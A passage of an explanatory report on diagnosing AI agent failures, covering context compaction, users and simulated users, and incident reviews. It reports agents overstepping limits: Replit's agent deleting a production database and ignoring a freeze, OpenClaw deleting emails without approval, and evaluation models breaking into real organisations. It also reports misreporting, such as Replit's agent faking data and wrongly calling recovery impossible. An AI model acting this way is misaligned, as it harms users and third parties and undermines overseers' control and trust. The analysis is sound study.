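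With the new summary, about 11 more of every 100 first actions failed or were blocked. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often, especially from the second action onwards. It seemed to lose its place in the task and then work to find it again.

It also had trouble recognising that it had finished. Min and colleagues sampled ten possible next actions for each kind of context at the final decision of each run. Under a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. The recent messages contain less information than the full history, so here the older text made the agent less likely to end the task.

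A further test measured how much recent messages still influence the agent after a compaction. It compared the agent's likely next actions with those it would take given the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the recent messages were kept in full, 0.233 when a summary replaced them and 0.289 when they were left out. By this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of their influence.

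Min and colleagues could not fully separate failures caused by facts the summary omitted from failures in which the agent misused facts the summary kept. An engineer can test a single case by adding the missing fact to the summary. If the agent then succeeds, the omission was the cause.

The follow-up study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ran the continuations to the end of the task. For each of 197 compactions, it ran nine continuations from the summary and nine from the uncompressed context. Of the 67 compactions in failed runs, 43 made no difference to the success rate, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Of the 130 in successful runs, 27 lowered it. With only nine continuations in each condition, many of the small differences could be due to chance. Only 11 of the 197 compactions reduced the number of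 successes by five or more out of nine.

Most summaries that precede a failure are therefore harmless, and an engineer who blames the last one before the wrong result will often be wrong. The engineer has to test each summary separately. The failures are also intermittent. As the researchers tightened the limit on context, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share it solved at least once. If an engineer repeats a failed run once and it succeeds, they can easily mistake the effect of a faulty summary for bad luck.

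### Whether the context or the model is at fault

Researchers disagree about how to classify these failures. Some hold that a model has an ability if it performs the operation correctly in isolation, so its failures elsewhere are caused by the context. Song and colleagues reasoned this way about the miscalculated average, and the later experiments support their reasoning. The largest models in Sinha and colleagues' test could still add correctly at turn 100 if the history was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the failure to flag an error results largely from how the harness labels text.

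The opposing view is that using a long or untidy context is an ability that only some models have. The same experiments also support this view. Given an identical history, larger models lost less accuracy as it grew longer, and thinking models were unaffected by errors in it. Since only the model differed, it must account for the difference in results.

Both views can be true of the same failure, because either a cleaner context or a better model would have prevented it. To decide which explains it better, an engineer needs to vary both the context and the model. An isolation test changes only the context, so it cannot rule out a fault in the model. The context is the better explanation if every available model fails in it, or if it lacks a fact that no model could guess. The case for an internal fault is stronger if comparable models succeed in the same context, or if further training removes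 the failure.

The label then depends on the criterion. The re-run criterion, which restores only what the environment or the harness should have supplied, settles several cases:

- **A dropped constraint** is an interaction failure. The harness replaced the user's words, and restoring them puts the input right, even if the same model wrote the summary.
- **Irrelevant tables** in a company's own database point to an internal fault, because the operator expects the agent to work with that database. If a search tool had added them without being asked, the failure would be an interaction failure.
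- **The model's own earlier mistake** is an internal fault, even though correcting the history makes the next step succeed. The correction repairs the model's work and not its input. If the mistake came from a tool's false reply, it is an interaction failure.

The origin criterion gives the same answer for the earlier mistake. The repair criterion may still point to the harness in all three cases, because changing what enters the context is usually easier than changing the model.

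### What each fix has achieved

**Removing text** helps when the agent no longer needs it. In the running-total task, models stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the last few turns, because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Few real tasks have this property. In AppWorld, keeping only recent messages worked about as well as a summary under limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. But under the tightest limit, success fell to 42.2%, against 72.8% with summaries, evidently because the most recent messages were not always the most relevant.

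**Reading the real state before acting** has produced large gains. In Roig's benchmark, Granite 4 Small's successes rose from 13 of 30 to 30 of 30 when it was told to inspect the database structure first. On a harder set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, with 240 runs for each version, although its instruction also gave zero as the answer for a missing company. Both results come from a first look at the data, so they do not measure the benefit of rereading a value that may have changed.

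Asking a model to recheck its own earlier answers is less effective. In the running-total task, it barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which made new errors while checking. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy collapsed sooner. A booking agent should therefore get the current fare from the airline rather than from its own notes. Repeated calls take time, and Min and colleagues' first study counts them as a fault when it scores summaries. That makes sense if nothing has changed since the last call, but an agent that learned to avoid repeated calls would be more likely to use stale fares.

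**Better instructions for writing summaries** recovered much of what compaction had cost. In the follow-up study, a language model examined the continuations after harmful compactions and revised the instructions accordingly. The agent itself stayed the same. The table gives average success over three runs with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Tasks | Full history | Recent messages only | Original summary instructions | Revised summary instructions |
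|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 84.1% | 53.2% | 78.6% | 84.7% |
| OfficeBench | 82.1% | 62.1% | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 85.8% | 64.2% | 74.2% | 80.8% |

Automatic revision needs checking because it can introduce false rules. In the first study, a wrong variable name in a summary caused an error, and the revising model often wrote a rule that variables do not persist between sessions. This rule contradicted the agent's standing instructions, which the researchers then gave to the revising model as well.

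**Keeping constraints outside the summary** is sensible but has less direct support. The agent's fixed instructions stayed in its context word for word in every condition with summaries, so the study did not measure the effect of keeping them there. The results do suggest that keeping fixed instructions is not enough, because a gap of five points remained in the retail tasks, where an agent serves a simulated customer under a shop's policy. The percentages are consistent with 40 tasks, in which case the gap is six successes in 120 attempts and could be due to chance. If the gap is real, one likely reason is that customers state some constraints during the conversation, and the summary replaces the only record of them. A harness could copy these constraints to a separate list that compaction leaves unchanged.

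It may be simpler to compact less. Without compaction, the AppWorld runs peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, far below what current models can read. Compaction also didn't reliably save money. Counting the tokens used to write the summaries, the revised method used 15% to 19% fewer tokens than the full history on the OfficeBench tasks, about the same number on the AppWorld tasks and 12% more on the retail tasks.

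**Training** changes the model instead of its context. ReSum and SUPO train agents to work from summaries of their own history, but neither of Min and colleagues' studies compares them with revised instructions. Other evidence is indirect. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on Roig's full benchmark, while DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Roig attributes the difference to V3.1's additional training for agent work. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from handling long contexts and how much from choosing better tools or recovering from errors. The result still gives an operator who cannot retrain the model a reason to test a newer one on the same saved contexts before rebuilding the harness.

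## Diagnosing and fixing failures that begin with users

Suppose an agent books the $150 flight, the airline adds $90 for a bag, and the customer complains. This could have happened in four ways. The customer may never have mentioned a bag, as in version (c) of the booking. They may have decided to take one only after the agent had paid. They may have mistakenly told the agent that they had no luggage. Or their first message may have said "with a checked bag", and the agent bought a fare without one anyway. Only in the last case is the model the first place to look for the fault.

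To separate them, an analyst can list the user's instructions, note the step at which the user gave each one, and compare the agent's action with the instructions it had received by then. If no instruction covers the bag, the request was incomplete. If the instruction came after the payment, the user changed the task, and the agent is responsible only for how it handled the change. If the instruction contradicts what the user wanted, the user made a mistake. If the user had already given a clear instruction, the analyst should check that it was still in the model's context before blaming the model, since a summary may have omitted it.

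The engineer can confirm the diagnosis by re-running the task with only the user's message changed, adding the missing detail, correcting the mistake or restating the changed task in full. Every request leaves something out, so the engineer also needs to check whether a gap matters. It matters only if different ways of filling it lead to results that the user would judge differently. For example, a traveller who doesn't mention a seat row may not mind where they sit, but most travellers will mind a $90 fee.

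### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. The logs rarely show whether the code was right, so the researchers looked for pushback, meaning messages in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They used GPT-5.4 to read each session as a whole and record every breakdown, with quotations as evidence.

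This produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. In a sample of 100, the model had sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer had accepted. It had also blamed the agent for problems that depended on files missing from the log. GPT-5.4 therefore checked each claim against its quotations in a second pass and kept 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

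| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Issued malformed commands | 2.9% |

Some constraint violations may be interaction failures, although this category looks like the clearest evidence against the model. In one violation, a developer asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in a single database column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. GPT-5.4 attributed 73.7% of constraint violations to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received, but this label was for cases that no more specific cause explained. The logs also don't contain the exact text that the model received at each step,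 and the conversation can look the same whether compaction removed a constraint or the model ignored it.

GPT-5.4 labeled the request as underspecified in 44.1% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent. In these cases, which make up about 12% of all episodes, the developer left out something consequential and the agent filled the gap in a plausible but unwanted way. For example, one developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. More than half of the episodes with misread intent did not get this label, so a misunderstanding is not by itself evidence of a vague request.

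These shares are rough, partly because the method misses every failure that nobody complained about. A developer may fix a small bug without mentioning it but is likely to object when the agent ignores an explicit instruction, so the study probably overstates the share of constraint violations and understates that of faulty code. Causes were also hard to label. Two researchers chose the same cause for 65% of 100 sampled episodes, their lowest agreement on any label, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer in 72%. GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause in 26.9% of all episodes.

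Changed instructions hardly appear in the results. The nearest category was inconsistent instructions, which Tang and colleagues merged with underspecified ones because it covered only 0.11% of cases. Yet developers often change direction once they see what an agent has produced. Either these changes seldom lead to complaints, or the complaints are given other labels. A user who writes "no, put it in the sidebar" may be correcting a mistake or asking for something new, and a reader can tell which only from the earlier messages.

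The mix of failures also varies with how people use the agent. Constraint violations appeared in 49.5% of episodes from command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and in 32.3% of those from code editors. Underspecified requests were a more common cause in editors (17.7%) than on the command line (11.2%). The two settings also differ in their agents and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of delegation. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell, but the share that involved a violated constraint rose.

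### Taking the user out of the run

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether the difficulty lies in the task or in working with a user. In its telecom tasks, the agent works for a phone company and helps a customer whose phone has stopped working properly. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or restart the phone. A *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer, uses 30 tools of its own to operate a mock phone.

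The researchers ran the same tasks in three ways:

- **Default:** the agent talks to the simulated customer and has to guide them through their part of the repair.
- **No user:** the agent receives a written summary of the problem and controls the phone itself.
- **Known plan:** the agent receives the correct sequence of actions in advance but still has to get the customer to carry out theirs.

The difference between the default condition and the run without a user measures how much success drops when the agent has to work through another person. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default condition, 18 points fewer than without a user. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42%, 25 points fewer. So about a quarter of GPT-4.1's failures (18 of 66 in every 100 tasks) and two-fifths of o4-mini's (25 of 58) disappeared when the agent worked alone. The remaining failures suggest that the model could not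 work out the repair even with full control. A known plan also raised success, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1.

Without the user, the agent works from a written summary that states the problem and the conditions for success more clearly than most customers would. The agent also no longer has to wait for someone else to act, and the simulator can no longer make mistakes. "Communication" in this comparison covers all of these changes.

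The results also come from older models. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran the 114 telecom tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and it solved between 83% and 97% of them, depending on which model played the customer. Guiding a user through a documented repair is evidently much easier for agents than it was, but knowing when to ask the user for something still seems to be hard.

### How agents fail to ask

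Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built *AppWorld-UL*, a set of 516 tasks that an agent should not be able to complete without consulting the user. They started from solvable tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps and removed a piece of information, made the request impossible as stated, or added a condition under which the user wanted to approve an action first. The simulated user knows the missing answers but reveals each one only when the agent asks about it.

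The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. It completed 61.8% of those with an impossible request, 60.8% of those that needed approval and 50.0% of those with missing information, but only 35.7% of those that combined two or three of these problems.

An agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks when it had to ask the user for information, 78.1% when it had all the user's answers from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The 41.8% counts only tasks in which the agent also asked every necessary question. This stricter measure probably explains little of the gap between 41.8% and 78.1%, because agents that completed a task had almost always asked them all.

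Chen and colleagues describe five ways in which agents went wrong. They do not say how common each one was. Applied to version (c) of the flight booking, they look like this:

1. The agent doesn't notice that fares differ in whether they include a bag, and books the lowest one.
2. It notices, but assumes without asking that the customer has only hand luggage.
3. It asks a vague question, such as "Is this fare all right?", and the customer says yes.
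4. It learns that the customer has a bag, then books a flight on the wrong day because it has lost track of the original request.
5. It asks about the bag and about travel insurance in one message, and takes the customer's "yes" as the answer to the wrong question.

All five traces end with an unsuitable booking after a request that never mentioned a bag, but the failures need different repairs. Telling the agent to ask more questions might help with the first two, would do little for the third, and could make the fifth more frequent. In failed tasks, agents had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, so most of the trouble seems to arise before the user answers, although some runs may have failed for other reasons before the question came up.

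These tasks also show that when a request is incomplete, the agent may or may not be at fault for the failure. In one task, the user asks the agent to attach a note about workouts, and the app contains two such notes. The agent can see both, so it can recognise that the request is ambiguous. If it picks one without asking, it has decided badly despite having enough information. But no agent could have known which note the user meant if the app had shown only one and the user had meant another, kept on paper.

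### How simulated users shift the blame

Developers usually test such agents with simulated users, because real ones are slow and expensive. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, checked whether failures with simulated users resemble failures with people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers of an online shop in 18 tasks from τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

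| Failed conversations | User responsible | Agent responsible | Both responsible | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 62.2% | 24.5% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| With simulators | 40.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The same agent appears to be a minor source of failures in conversations with people but the main source in conversations with simulators. Seshadri and colleagues explain that people misunderstand things, communicate ambiguously and follow instructions only in part, whereas simulators follow their instructions more exactly. An engineer relying on simulated runs might spend months improving how the agent carries out actions, even though most failures with people began in the conversation.

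The size of the shift is uncertain. The counts are 28 failures against 18, and with samples this small, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researchers also assigned the labels themselves and give no rubric for them. Finally, the participants were following a written script. Someone who forgets an item on it counts as a user who erred, but real customers rarely forget what they came to buy. So 62.2% is not an estimate of how many failures users cause in deployed systems.

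A newer comparison found a smaller shift for ordinary simulators. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulated runs with 483 human conversations in which GPT-5.2 was the agent. With a plain simulator, the share of failures attributed to users differed from the human figure by 8 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model that played the user. They do not report whether the simulated share was higher or lower. With existing methods for making simulators more like real people, the difference was 23 to 73 points, so a simulator that sounds more human can give a less accurate picture of who is at fault.

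In other ways, simulators make the agent's job easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more polite and cooperative than the people, supplied more details at once, and seldom showed annoyance at the agent's mistakes. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the human participants, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but it resembled them less overall.

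The test's scoring can also mark successful runs as failures. In the same study, people reviewed runs that the automatic check had marked as failures and judged 70.6% of them to be successes. The check compares the final database with one expected result, so it can fail a run that ended in a correct refusal or another acceptable outcome. Analysts should therefore confirm that a run failed before deciding who caused the failure.

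### When the simulator makes the mistake

A simulated user can also violate its instructions. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulator, and the agent's average score across four kinds of customer service ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. They then had a language model check each conversation against the simulator's private instructions. In 24.4% of the runs where the agent succeeded, the simulator had violated those instructions.

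The simulated users' most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Early disclosure happened in 480 runs and lowered the agent's success rate by 4 points on average. Simulated users departed from their goal in only 134 runs, for instance by ending the conversation too soon, but this cut the success rate by 52 points. The benchmark counts the resulting failures against the agent.

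Published rates of simulator error vary widely, partly because they count different things:

| Study | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | The simulator makes the task impossible to complete | 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations |
| Barres and colleagues | Any mistake, including harmless ones | 47%, 40% and 16% of the same conversations |
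| Jain and Sandhu | Any violation of the simulator's instructions | 14% to 40% of conversations, depending on the simulator |
| Chen and colleagues | A reply that a person with the same knowledge would not give | 1.3% of replies |

The last rate is per reply, so a long conversation is more likely to contain an error. The simulator in AppWorld-UL also has an easier task, since it only matches each question to a short list of prepared answers.

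Barres and colleagues attribute the low error rates in telecom to the mock phone. A simulated customer who is asked about the signal can read it from the phone instead of making something up. Critical errors occurred in 3 of 50 telecom conversations and 6 of 50 retail conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in total errors (8 against 20) is more convincing.

But in Jain and Sandhu's tests, all seven simulators broke their instructions more often in telecom than in any other area. One likely reason is that Jain and Sandhu count early disclosure as a violation. Tools such as a mock phone constrain what a simulated user does more than what it says, so they don't stop it from revealing information too soon.

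Critical simulator errors can distort a diagnosis even when they are fairly rare. GPT-4.1 failed 26% of the retail tasks in τ²-Bench. If simulator errors made 12% of the conversations impossible to complete, they could account for nearly half of those failures. The sample contained only six such errors, so the true share could be much lower or higher, but the possibility is reason enough for an engineer to read the user's side of a failed test before changing the agent. Repeating important tests with several simulators, and a smaller set with people, helps show whether the result depends on one simulator's behavior.

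### What the label "user-caused" can hide

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Both groups attempted tasks from the same set with the same agent:

| | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| Tasks completed, participants aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
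| Right action taken with wrong details | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| Average words per user message | 12.6 | 12.4 |

The overall difference in success remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length, so speakers of African American Vernacular English do not seem to have failed because they wrote less. The agent more often took the right kind of action for these speakers but got the details wrong, such as exchanging an item for the wrong replacement.

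An analyst who reads one of these failed conversations might reasonably label it "ambiguous request" and assign the failure to the user. A set of such labels could hide that the system serves one group worse, even if each label looks defensible. The researchers did not break down their 62.2% by dialect, so nobody can tell how often this happened in their labels.

Calling a failure "user-caused" implies both that the agent would have succeeded if the user had written something different and that the user did something wrong. Re-running the agent with a changed message can support only the first claim. To test the second, an engineer could have someone restate the failed messages in Standard American English, without adding information, and re-run the agent from the same point many times. If the agent succeeds more often, the original messages contained everything it needed. An operator who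 serves the American public should expect ordinary American dialects, so in that case the fault lies in how the model interprets them.

Seshadri and colleagues did not run this experiment. They recruited by race and dialect together, so they also can't separate the effect of wording from that of other differences between the groups. They tested only GPT-4o, now an old model, so the size of the gap in current agents is unknown.

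Simulated users would probably not have revealed the problem. Across levels of difficulty, success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. To find a gap between groups of users, an operator has to compare the success rates of real users in each group. It also helps to reserve "user error" for statements that were false or contrary to the user's own goal, and to record other cases as requests the agent did not understand. Deliberate deception needs separate treatment because people who learn to exploit an agent will adapt to the fix.

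### Comparing the fixes

Clarifying questions are useful when the agent can tell that it lacks information. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.8% to 78.1% when it had the answers from the start, which is roughly the most that perfect questioning could gain on those tasks. Asking more often is not enough, since some agents asked more questions than others but completed fewer tasks. In successful runs, the task required 80% to 91% of the questions asked. A good time to ask is when the agent has found a choice, such as two fares, only one of which includes a bag. The question should name the options and their prices, and cover one decision at a time.

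Asking the user to confirm a consequential action can also catch gaps that the agent never noticed. If the booking agent has to show "$150 fare, no checked bag, $90 to add one" before it pays, the customer can correct it even if nobody foresaw the problem. Too many requests for approval are a nuisance, and some developers in Tang and colleagues' study had told their agents to stop asking. The same study suggests that approval matters most at explicit limits on the agent's authority. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had crossed such a limit, for example by finalising a release without permission.

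Instructing an agent to ask before a payment or deletion may not be enough, because these agents had already ignored similar instructions. The best agent on AppWorld-UL's approval tasks, built on Qwen 3.7 Max, completed only 67.7% of them. It is safer to have the harness block the payment or deletion until the user approves it.

The evidence for better forms is more indirect. A booking form with a field for luggage would prevent version (c). Chen and colleagues supplied all the user's answers at the start, which is much like giving the agent a perfectly completed form. Even then, GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than in the original AppWorld, where it reached 85.3%. One reason they suggest is that the agent had to combine the answers with a separate main instruction. A harness that uses a form should probably write the answers into the request. But a form can ask only about what its designer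 foresaw, and it cannot help when the agent discovers halfway through that the flight has sold out.

Training on real dialogue could teach an agent to cope with people who are vague, impatient or inconsistent. The best argument for it so far is that simulated users are flawed. When Jain and Sandhu's simulators disclosed information early, successful runs contained about one fewer tool call, and the agent asked slightly fewer questions. An agent trained on such runs would earn full reward for gathering less information, and might then ask real customers too few questions. Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent to test this.

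Attempts to build better user simulators from conversation data suggest that the gains may be modest. In Zhou and colleagues' study, four specialised simulators resembled people less closely than the best general models did. Kantharuban and Mueller trained a system to write instructions for a simulator, using about 170,000 conversations, some between people and some between people and language models. Compared with a plain simulator, the instructed simulator brought the share of failures attributed to users closer to the human figure with two of the three models they tried, and slightly further from it with the third. An operator who trains an agent on its own logs should check whose conversations they contain, because customers the agent serves badly may give up early and leave few successful examples to learn from.

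## Reviewing an incident that cannot be run again

Engineers can repeat a benchmark failure until they find its cause, because the environment resets and they know the correct outcome in advance. They cannot rerun an incident in which a deployed agent deletes a company's customer records, and by the next day the data, the conversation and even the model may have changed. The full logs usually belong to a company with an interest in what they show, so outside reviewers have only the screenshots that one of the parties chose to publish.

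The parties also have reasons to prefer certain explanations. A vendor may blame a setting it has already fixed, and a user may blame the agent. The agent will often apologise for everything, which makes the model look like the only cause. Re-running a similar task can show that a suspected cause can produce such a failure, but not that it did so in the original incident.

### How a CAST review works

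Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a method for reviewing accidents, based on Leveson's view that they can arise from interactions among parts that all work. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem. Every person, company or program that can influence the outcome is a controller. Each controller acts on a *process model*, which is its picture of the system's current state, and can cause an accident if that picture is wrong. Controllers rely on feedback to keep their process models accurate.

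Adapted to an AI agent, a review has five steps:

1. Build a timeline from dated records, and mark the entries that rest on one party's word.
2. State the constraints that should have prevented the harm, such as "the agent must not change live data while it builds an app".
3. For each constraint, name who or what was supposed to enforce it. Start with the agent and work outwards to the harness, the user, the vendor and anyone who oversees them.
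4. For each of these parties, record what it did, what it knew or assumed, and why that assumption seemed reasonable.
5. Find the information that never reached the party that needed it.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The aircraft had no fault, but its crew took off from runway 26, which was too short, instead of runway 22. Reviewers who looked only at the last people to act would report that the pilots failed to compare their compass with the runway heading.

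CAST also covers the parties around the pilots. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the crew's chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed its local notices to the airline, but the airline left them out of the flight papers because it expected the control tower's broadcast to include them, and the broadcast did not include them all. One tired controller was doing two jobs, and cleared the flight for takeoff while it stood at the wrong runway. His superiors had said that two people should do those jobs, but had never put this in the official staffing policy. Several of the parties assumed that somebody else had dealt with the danger.

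### Hindsight and root causes

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming. Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how it can mislead a reviewer. The operators expected alarms during a start-up, the sensors missed the hot spots, and everyone at the plant believed that the two substances in the reactor could not react with each other. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the composition of one substance had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot and did not respond to its alarms, which sounds reckless to a reviewer who knows the outcome.

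To resist hindsight bias, a reviewer separates the information that existed from the information each party could see when it acted. For a model, that means the text in its context at each step. The reviewer should also be slow to assume that a model acted for the same reason a person would have. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that people can make sense of their colleagues' behaviour, but that agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would, and that more capable models may be harder to understand.

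Many incident reports end by naming a root cause. The MIT course calls this habit "root cause seduction", because a single cause gives an illusion of control. An organisation that repairs only that cause may have much the same accident again. Calling one cause the root is also a choice about what to fix or whom to blame. If an agent deletes live data because the platform gave it access and because it ignored an order to stop, removing either condition would have prevented the loss, so both pass the usual test for a cause.

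A list of twenty contributing factors can leave nobody responsible unless the review gives every repair an owner and a priority. Reviewers can do this without claiming that one defect explains everything. The MIT course leaves blame to the courts, which doesn't help a customer who wants to know who will pay for the lost data. Such reviews also take a long time, but Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blogger's summary of Leveson's handbook on CAST, argues that an organisation can learn more from fewer accidents if it studies them in greater depth.

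The first uncorrected error in a trace remains worth finding, but a review then asks why nothing stopped the run from doing harm.

### Replit's agent and the production database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reconstructs the events from his dated posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and then that it had deleted his production database, which held the live records. On 19 July he found that he could restore the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. On 20 July he asked the agent to freeze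 the code, and it made another change within seconds.

Both sides agree on the main facts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable", as SFist (2025) reported. SaaStr explains that the test version of the app and the live one shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Three constraints should have limited the damage:

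| Constraint | Who or what was to enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the app must not change live data | Replit's platform | One database served both purposes |
| Nothing may change during a freeze | The agent alone, on written instructions | The agent continued to make changes |
| The user must be able to recover lost data | Replit's backups, with the agent as guide | The backups worked, but the agent said recovery was impossible |

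The agent's reasons are much less certain. Many reports say it "panicked", a word that Tom's Hardware shows came from the agent's own reply when Lemkin questioned it. A model generates such a reply from the conversation so far, which included Lemkin's accusations, so the reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. NDTV reports that Masad promised a postmortem, and the platform's logs would be a better source for one than the agent's reply.

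The supposed cover-up is also in doubt. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent invented 4,000 user records to hide the damage. But The Register reports that Lemkin complained about fake data before the deletion, and it mentions the 4,000 invented people separately, without saying when they were invented.

SaaStr calls the false statement about recovery a deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. An agent without that information could give a wrong answer without intending to deceive. The Stack criticises Lemkin for taking the agent's word. In CAST's terms, the information existed and Lemkin could have looked it up, but the agent he asked did not have access to it.

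None of this excuses the model entirely. Lemkin says he gave the instruction eleven times in capital letters. By SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It should have stopped and reported the empty results. It should also have said that it did not know whether the data could be recovered. Lemkin's posts do not show whether the freeze was still in the model's context when it acted. The agent's later admission that it broke the rule does not settle this, because his complaints would have put the rule back into its context.

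Replit soon announced separate databases, easier restoration and a planning-only mode for the agent. Its current documentation says each published app gets its own production database, although owners of some older databases have to turn this on. This separation enforces the first constraint. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### OpenClaw and the deleted emails

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent worked well on a test inbox for weeks. When she connected it to her larger, real inbox in February 2026, it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

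Almost all of this comes from Yue's own posts. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an anonymous review of the public accounts, found no published session logs, full prompt or report from OpenClaw's developers. The review dates her first post to 20 February, but the copy in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* is dated 23 February, so even a simple timeline can't be established without the original documents.

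Yue believes that compaction removed her instruction to wait. Summaries can drop constraints, and a small test inbox may never have filled the context, which would explain the weeks of success. But this is her inference, and according to CoClaw she had also encouraged the agent to be proactive, so the model may have had two conflicting instructions. The text the model received just before the first deletion would show whether the harness had lost the instruction to wait or the model had disregarded it. An engineer could build an inbox of the same size and measure how often compaction drops such an instruction, but the result would only make Yue's explanation more or less likely.

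The failure to stop is a separate problem and may have a different cause. CoClaw notes that OpenClaw's documentation describes plain stop commands, and that a session can continue after the user's device disconnects. Yue's messages may never have reached the model during the run, in which case the fault lay in the harness or the connection. The model has a serious defect if it received them and carried on.

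Even if the harness did lose the instruction, the model should still have asked before deleting hundreds of someone's emails, because asking takes little time and deleted mail can be hard to recover. This criticism would be weaker if the summary had stated that Yue had already approved the deletions. The agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but such a promise has no effect on future sessions unless the harness stores it.

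### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

The third case has the best records, but one of the parties holds most of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

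The earliest of the three incidents dates from April 2026. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

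Much of the problem came from how the runs were set up and supervised. The prompt was false, and it set no limits on where the model could search. Neither company had properly checked for open connections or watched the runs as they happened, and Anthropic does not say which of them was responsible for doing so. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, because the runs were meant to measure what they could do.

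A reviewer who knows that the targets were real might blame the models for not seeing it at once. That would be hindsight bias, because such exercises often contain realistic details. The fairer question is what each model did once it had evidence:

| Model | Evidence that the target was real | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real | Continued in all four |
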